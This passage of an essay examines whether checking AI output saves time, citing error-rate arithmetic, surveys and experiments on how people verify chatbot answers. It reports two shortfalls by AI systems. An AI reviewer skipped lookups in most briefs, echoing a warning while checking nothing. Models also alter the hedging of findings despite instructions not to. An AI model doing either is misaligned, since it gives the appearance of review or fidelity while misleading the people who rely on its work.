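Evans argued that someone who has to check every number in a table might as well compile it. Improving a model from 85% right to 91% doesn't help, because the reader still doesn't know which numbers are wrong. If there are mistakes, Evans wrote, "it doesn't matter how many there are", so only a model that was always right would remove the need to check.

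This is correct for a table where every cell must be right. A 99.5% success rate doesn't show which cell is wrong, so the specialist above would still have to check all 40 figures.

But many tables don't have to meet that standard, and for those the percentage matters. At 98%, skipping the check saves the specialist 88 minutes and lets through 0.8 wrong figures on average, which is worthwhile if a wrong figure takes less than 110 minutes to deal with later. At 99.5%, skipping the check saves 82 minutes and lets through only 0.2 wrong figures, so the limit rises to 410 minutes. A better model therefore makes unchecked output good enough for more purposes, provided the user knows roughly what its error rate is.

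Lijo applies the same reasoning to the consultants who had to choose a brand. GPT-4 made them faster but more often wrong. Using it was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong choice took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time, which seems unlikely for advice to a chief executive.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued instead that AI is useful despite its errors whenever checking its output is faster than doing the work. Finding a product that meets a list of specifications may take an hour, while confirming that a suggested product meets them takes minutes. Checking is faster when the conditions are explicit and any answer that meets them will do. It isn't faster for the Japanese smartphone figure, because most of the work was choosing the definition and the source. Confirming that one product meets the specifications also doesn't show whether the chatbot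 missed a better one.

Errors also matter little in some uses. A weak idea in a brainstorming list wastes a few seconds, and a wrong lead wastes one search. Evans thought the best uses so far were those where errors don't matter or are easy to see. The main risk is that a rough figure from someone's notes ends up in a finished report.

Checking a random sample of figures can put an upper limit on the error rate, but it takes more checks than people might expect. If *n* randomly chosen figures are all right, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.5% therefore takes about 600 correct figures, or 15 reports with 40 figures each. Sampling is weak within a single report. If ten of 40 figures check out, the report could still contain nine wrong ones, because a random sample of ten would miss all nine about 5% of the time.

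Sampling works better for frequently repeated tasks. Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5 write 140 short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and found no errors other than those planted for the experiment. That puts the share of faulty briefs below about 2.1%. The result is encouraging for well-specified lookups, but it doesn't apply to other kinds of tasks, and a new model requires a new sample.

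Human analysts make mistakes too. The consultants who worked without AI chose the wrong brand 15.5% of the time. An analyst who got each figure right 98% of the time would produce an error-free 40-figure table only 45% of the time. AI's errors should therefore be compared with those that remain in human work, and *GDPval* acknowledges that its calculations leave out the time people spend reviewing one another's work. However, analysts usually remember which cells gave them trouble and can warn the client. OpenAI's sample report contained no such warning about Japan.

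### Specialists and newcomers

Evans conceded that an expert who has to write a 20-page report could turn a couple of days' work into a couple of hours and fix all the mistakes. The expert would probably miss some, given how many false claims the doctoral students accepted in their own fields. But the time saving is plausible, because an expert can recognise many correct statements without looking them up and knows where to check the rest.

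*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically how differences in checking ability can divide a workforce. In the model, a worker can do a task, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Two workers who differ only slightly in how well they detect errors may make very different choices. A worker who checks well can become more valuable to an employer, while one who checks badly may rationally stop checking because the effort catches so few errors. The employer may then get worse work than before AI arrived, even if no one is careless or overconfident. The model does not estimate how many real workers fall into each group.

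A newcomer can still save time by using a chatbot for things that are easy to confirm, such as the field's vocabulary, the names of its main data series and a list of questions to ask. The newcomer can then read how the series define their terms, which they would have to do without a chatbot too. Asking for a finished table is riskier, because the newcomer can skip that reading without noticing.

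### Do people check?

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, including 13% who always did, and 24% said they rarely or never did. About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which is a poor way to catch plausible wrong answers because they look right.

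People may not check an AI's answer even when its sources are a click away. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 experiment in which 308 people received eight difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system. Half the answers were wrong, and half came with links to sources. 189 participants never clicked a link. They had little at stake, so professionals might check more often.

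Little research has examined how people check chatbot answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed evidence relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organizations offer to the public or their staff. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on an answer, but only six of the 18 it classified looked at whether people verified it. Measuring reliance is a poor substitute for measuring verification, because someone may reject a wrong answer on a hunch, or check it and still miss the error.

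In *When humans stop thinking*, a study of service workers, Le and Kunz (2026) argue that people neglect to check AI output when they don't expect to be held accountable for checking it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* summarised the finding more broadly as "no one was paying attention to the errors".

The six experiments had 1,370 participants. In one, people played employees of a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two of the posts contradicted the client's instructions, including one that claimed the shop never closed. Some participants learned they would have to justify their decisions to a manager, while others learned a basic check would do. Those who felt less accountable were more complacent, and more complacent people were more likely to approve the two faulty posts. The pattern appeared again among 160 retail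 workers. In another experiment, the link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when the task was complex and the workload heavy.

The evidence for cause and effect is weaker than the design suggests, because the analysis appears to use participants' own ratings of how accountable they felt rather than the instructions they had received. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully. The finding is still plausible, and it implies that asking a named person to check works better than saying "somebody should check this".

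### Which ways of checking work?

Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without sources and explanations:

| What accompanied the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer whether it was right or wrong. Most chatbots with search give an explanation and sources together, and that combination barely reduced agreement with wrong answers. When the system was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not, although the sources were mostly accurate. The questions were trivia that most people would get wrong, so these rates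 are weak evidence about specialists.

Contradictions inside an explanation also helped people notice wrong answers. The system answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction, and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Checking whether an answer's own numbers support its conclusion takes little effort and is worth doing, but a consistent answer can still be wrong.

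General warnings are less promising than descriptions of where a system tends to fail, which helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which the usual notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. A firm could write descriptions of likely failures from its own record of mistakes.

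Error checklists seem most useful for catching clerical errors. More of the NASA scientists noticed false citation details with a checklist, but software can do much of that checking.

Better evidence supports having experts judge reasoned disputes. The doctoral students judged far more of the planted claims correctly after a separate model challenged their verdicts. A professional could apply this by asking a different system to search for evidence against the important claims, then judging the disagreements.

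Asking a model to list its assumptions takes little effort and targets errors that a lookup misses. If an answer defines "adoption" as share of web traffic, the reader can object at once. The evidence that this helps is indirect. Answers from the best models identified which version of a mutual fund they had used, but answers in the study of shortened questions rarely included the assumptions behind them. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people send ChatGPT follow-up requests, such as asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, people submitted the same answer as before, and their confidence rose more often than it fell. Asking for definitions, dates and populations is probably safer than asking for self-criticism, because it gives the reader something to check.

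Automated fact-checking could make each check nearly free. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so people will use more unverified output. But *LLM verification* (2025) suggests that models may be better at refereeing papers than at writing them, in which case checking could get cheaper too.

In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked briefs that each contained nine figures, and 30% of the briefs had one planted error. The reviewer could look up the original figures one at a time. When its instructions gave the true error rate, no errors got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure after review. It corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that exposed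 it.

The reviewer was following instructions that set a price for each lookup and each missed error. At a true error rate of 3%, skipping the check would have been cheaper. Adding a warning that the drafter's record was unverified made little difference, because the reviewer often repeated the warning and then checked nothing. The practical lesson is to require and record a lookup for every important figure, instead of asking a model to decide how much checking a draft needs. This was a small study by one researcher, and the reviewer only had to match figures to filings, so the study did not test whether a model can spot an unsuitable definition.

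*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out that if a model makes an error consistently, it can't detect that error by checking its own answer. *DeepFact*'s checker, which searched the literature separately, still misjudged about one claim in six. Fahn and Li add that people scrutinise work less once an algorithm has checked it, so an imperfect checker could let through more errors than its accuracy suggests.

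### Analysis

In data analysis, the choices behind the numbers often take the longest to check. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) notes that judging whether a statistical method suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the method. So a chatbot saves little of that effort, and someone who lacks the knowledge can't make up for it by checking more carefully.

An analyst can shorten the checking by making those choices before sending the request. Asking for "phones in use, by operating system, at the end of 2024, from a named survey, with a link to the table" turns an underspecified question into a series of lookups. Each figure then takes a minute or two to check, and the survey's method needs checking only once. If no such survey exists, the analyst finds out early.

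Leaving out figures that the argument doesn't need also helps. If each figure has a 98% chance of being right, cutting a report from 40 figures to ten raises the chance that all are right from 45% to 82%. Keeping all 40 and reducing the error rate from 2% to 0.5% would help about as much. With only ten figures, the analyst can also check them all.

### Writing

A chatbot's writing takes less work to check when the user supplies the facts. A manager who gives it notes on a meeting can compare the draft with the notes, and already knows what happened. The comparison still needs care, because models often change how certain a finding sounds, even when told not to. It helps to look for "may", "some", "in this sample" and the dates, since a sentence can still read smoothly after one of them is dropped. If the chatbot supplies new facts, the draft takes as long to check as an analysis would.

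Fixing an AI draft before sending it can take as much work as the draft saved. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), an interview study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, found that drafts became valuable mainly once workers had made them safe to send to clients. Some drafts did not suit the local context, and workers sometimes abandoned them because fixing them took too much effort.

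Writers can also leave the checking to their readers. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 18.9% of respondents described AI shifting work onto other people, such as when colleagues sent them unreviewed text that they had to verify or cut down. One objected to a label asking recipients to check AI-generated content for accuracy, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" This can also waste time overall. If ten people each spend 15 minutes checking a memo that its author could have checked in 20, they spend two and a half hours to save the author 20 minutes.
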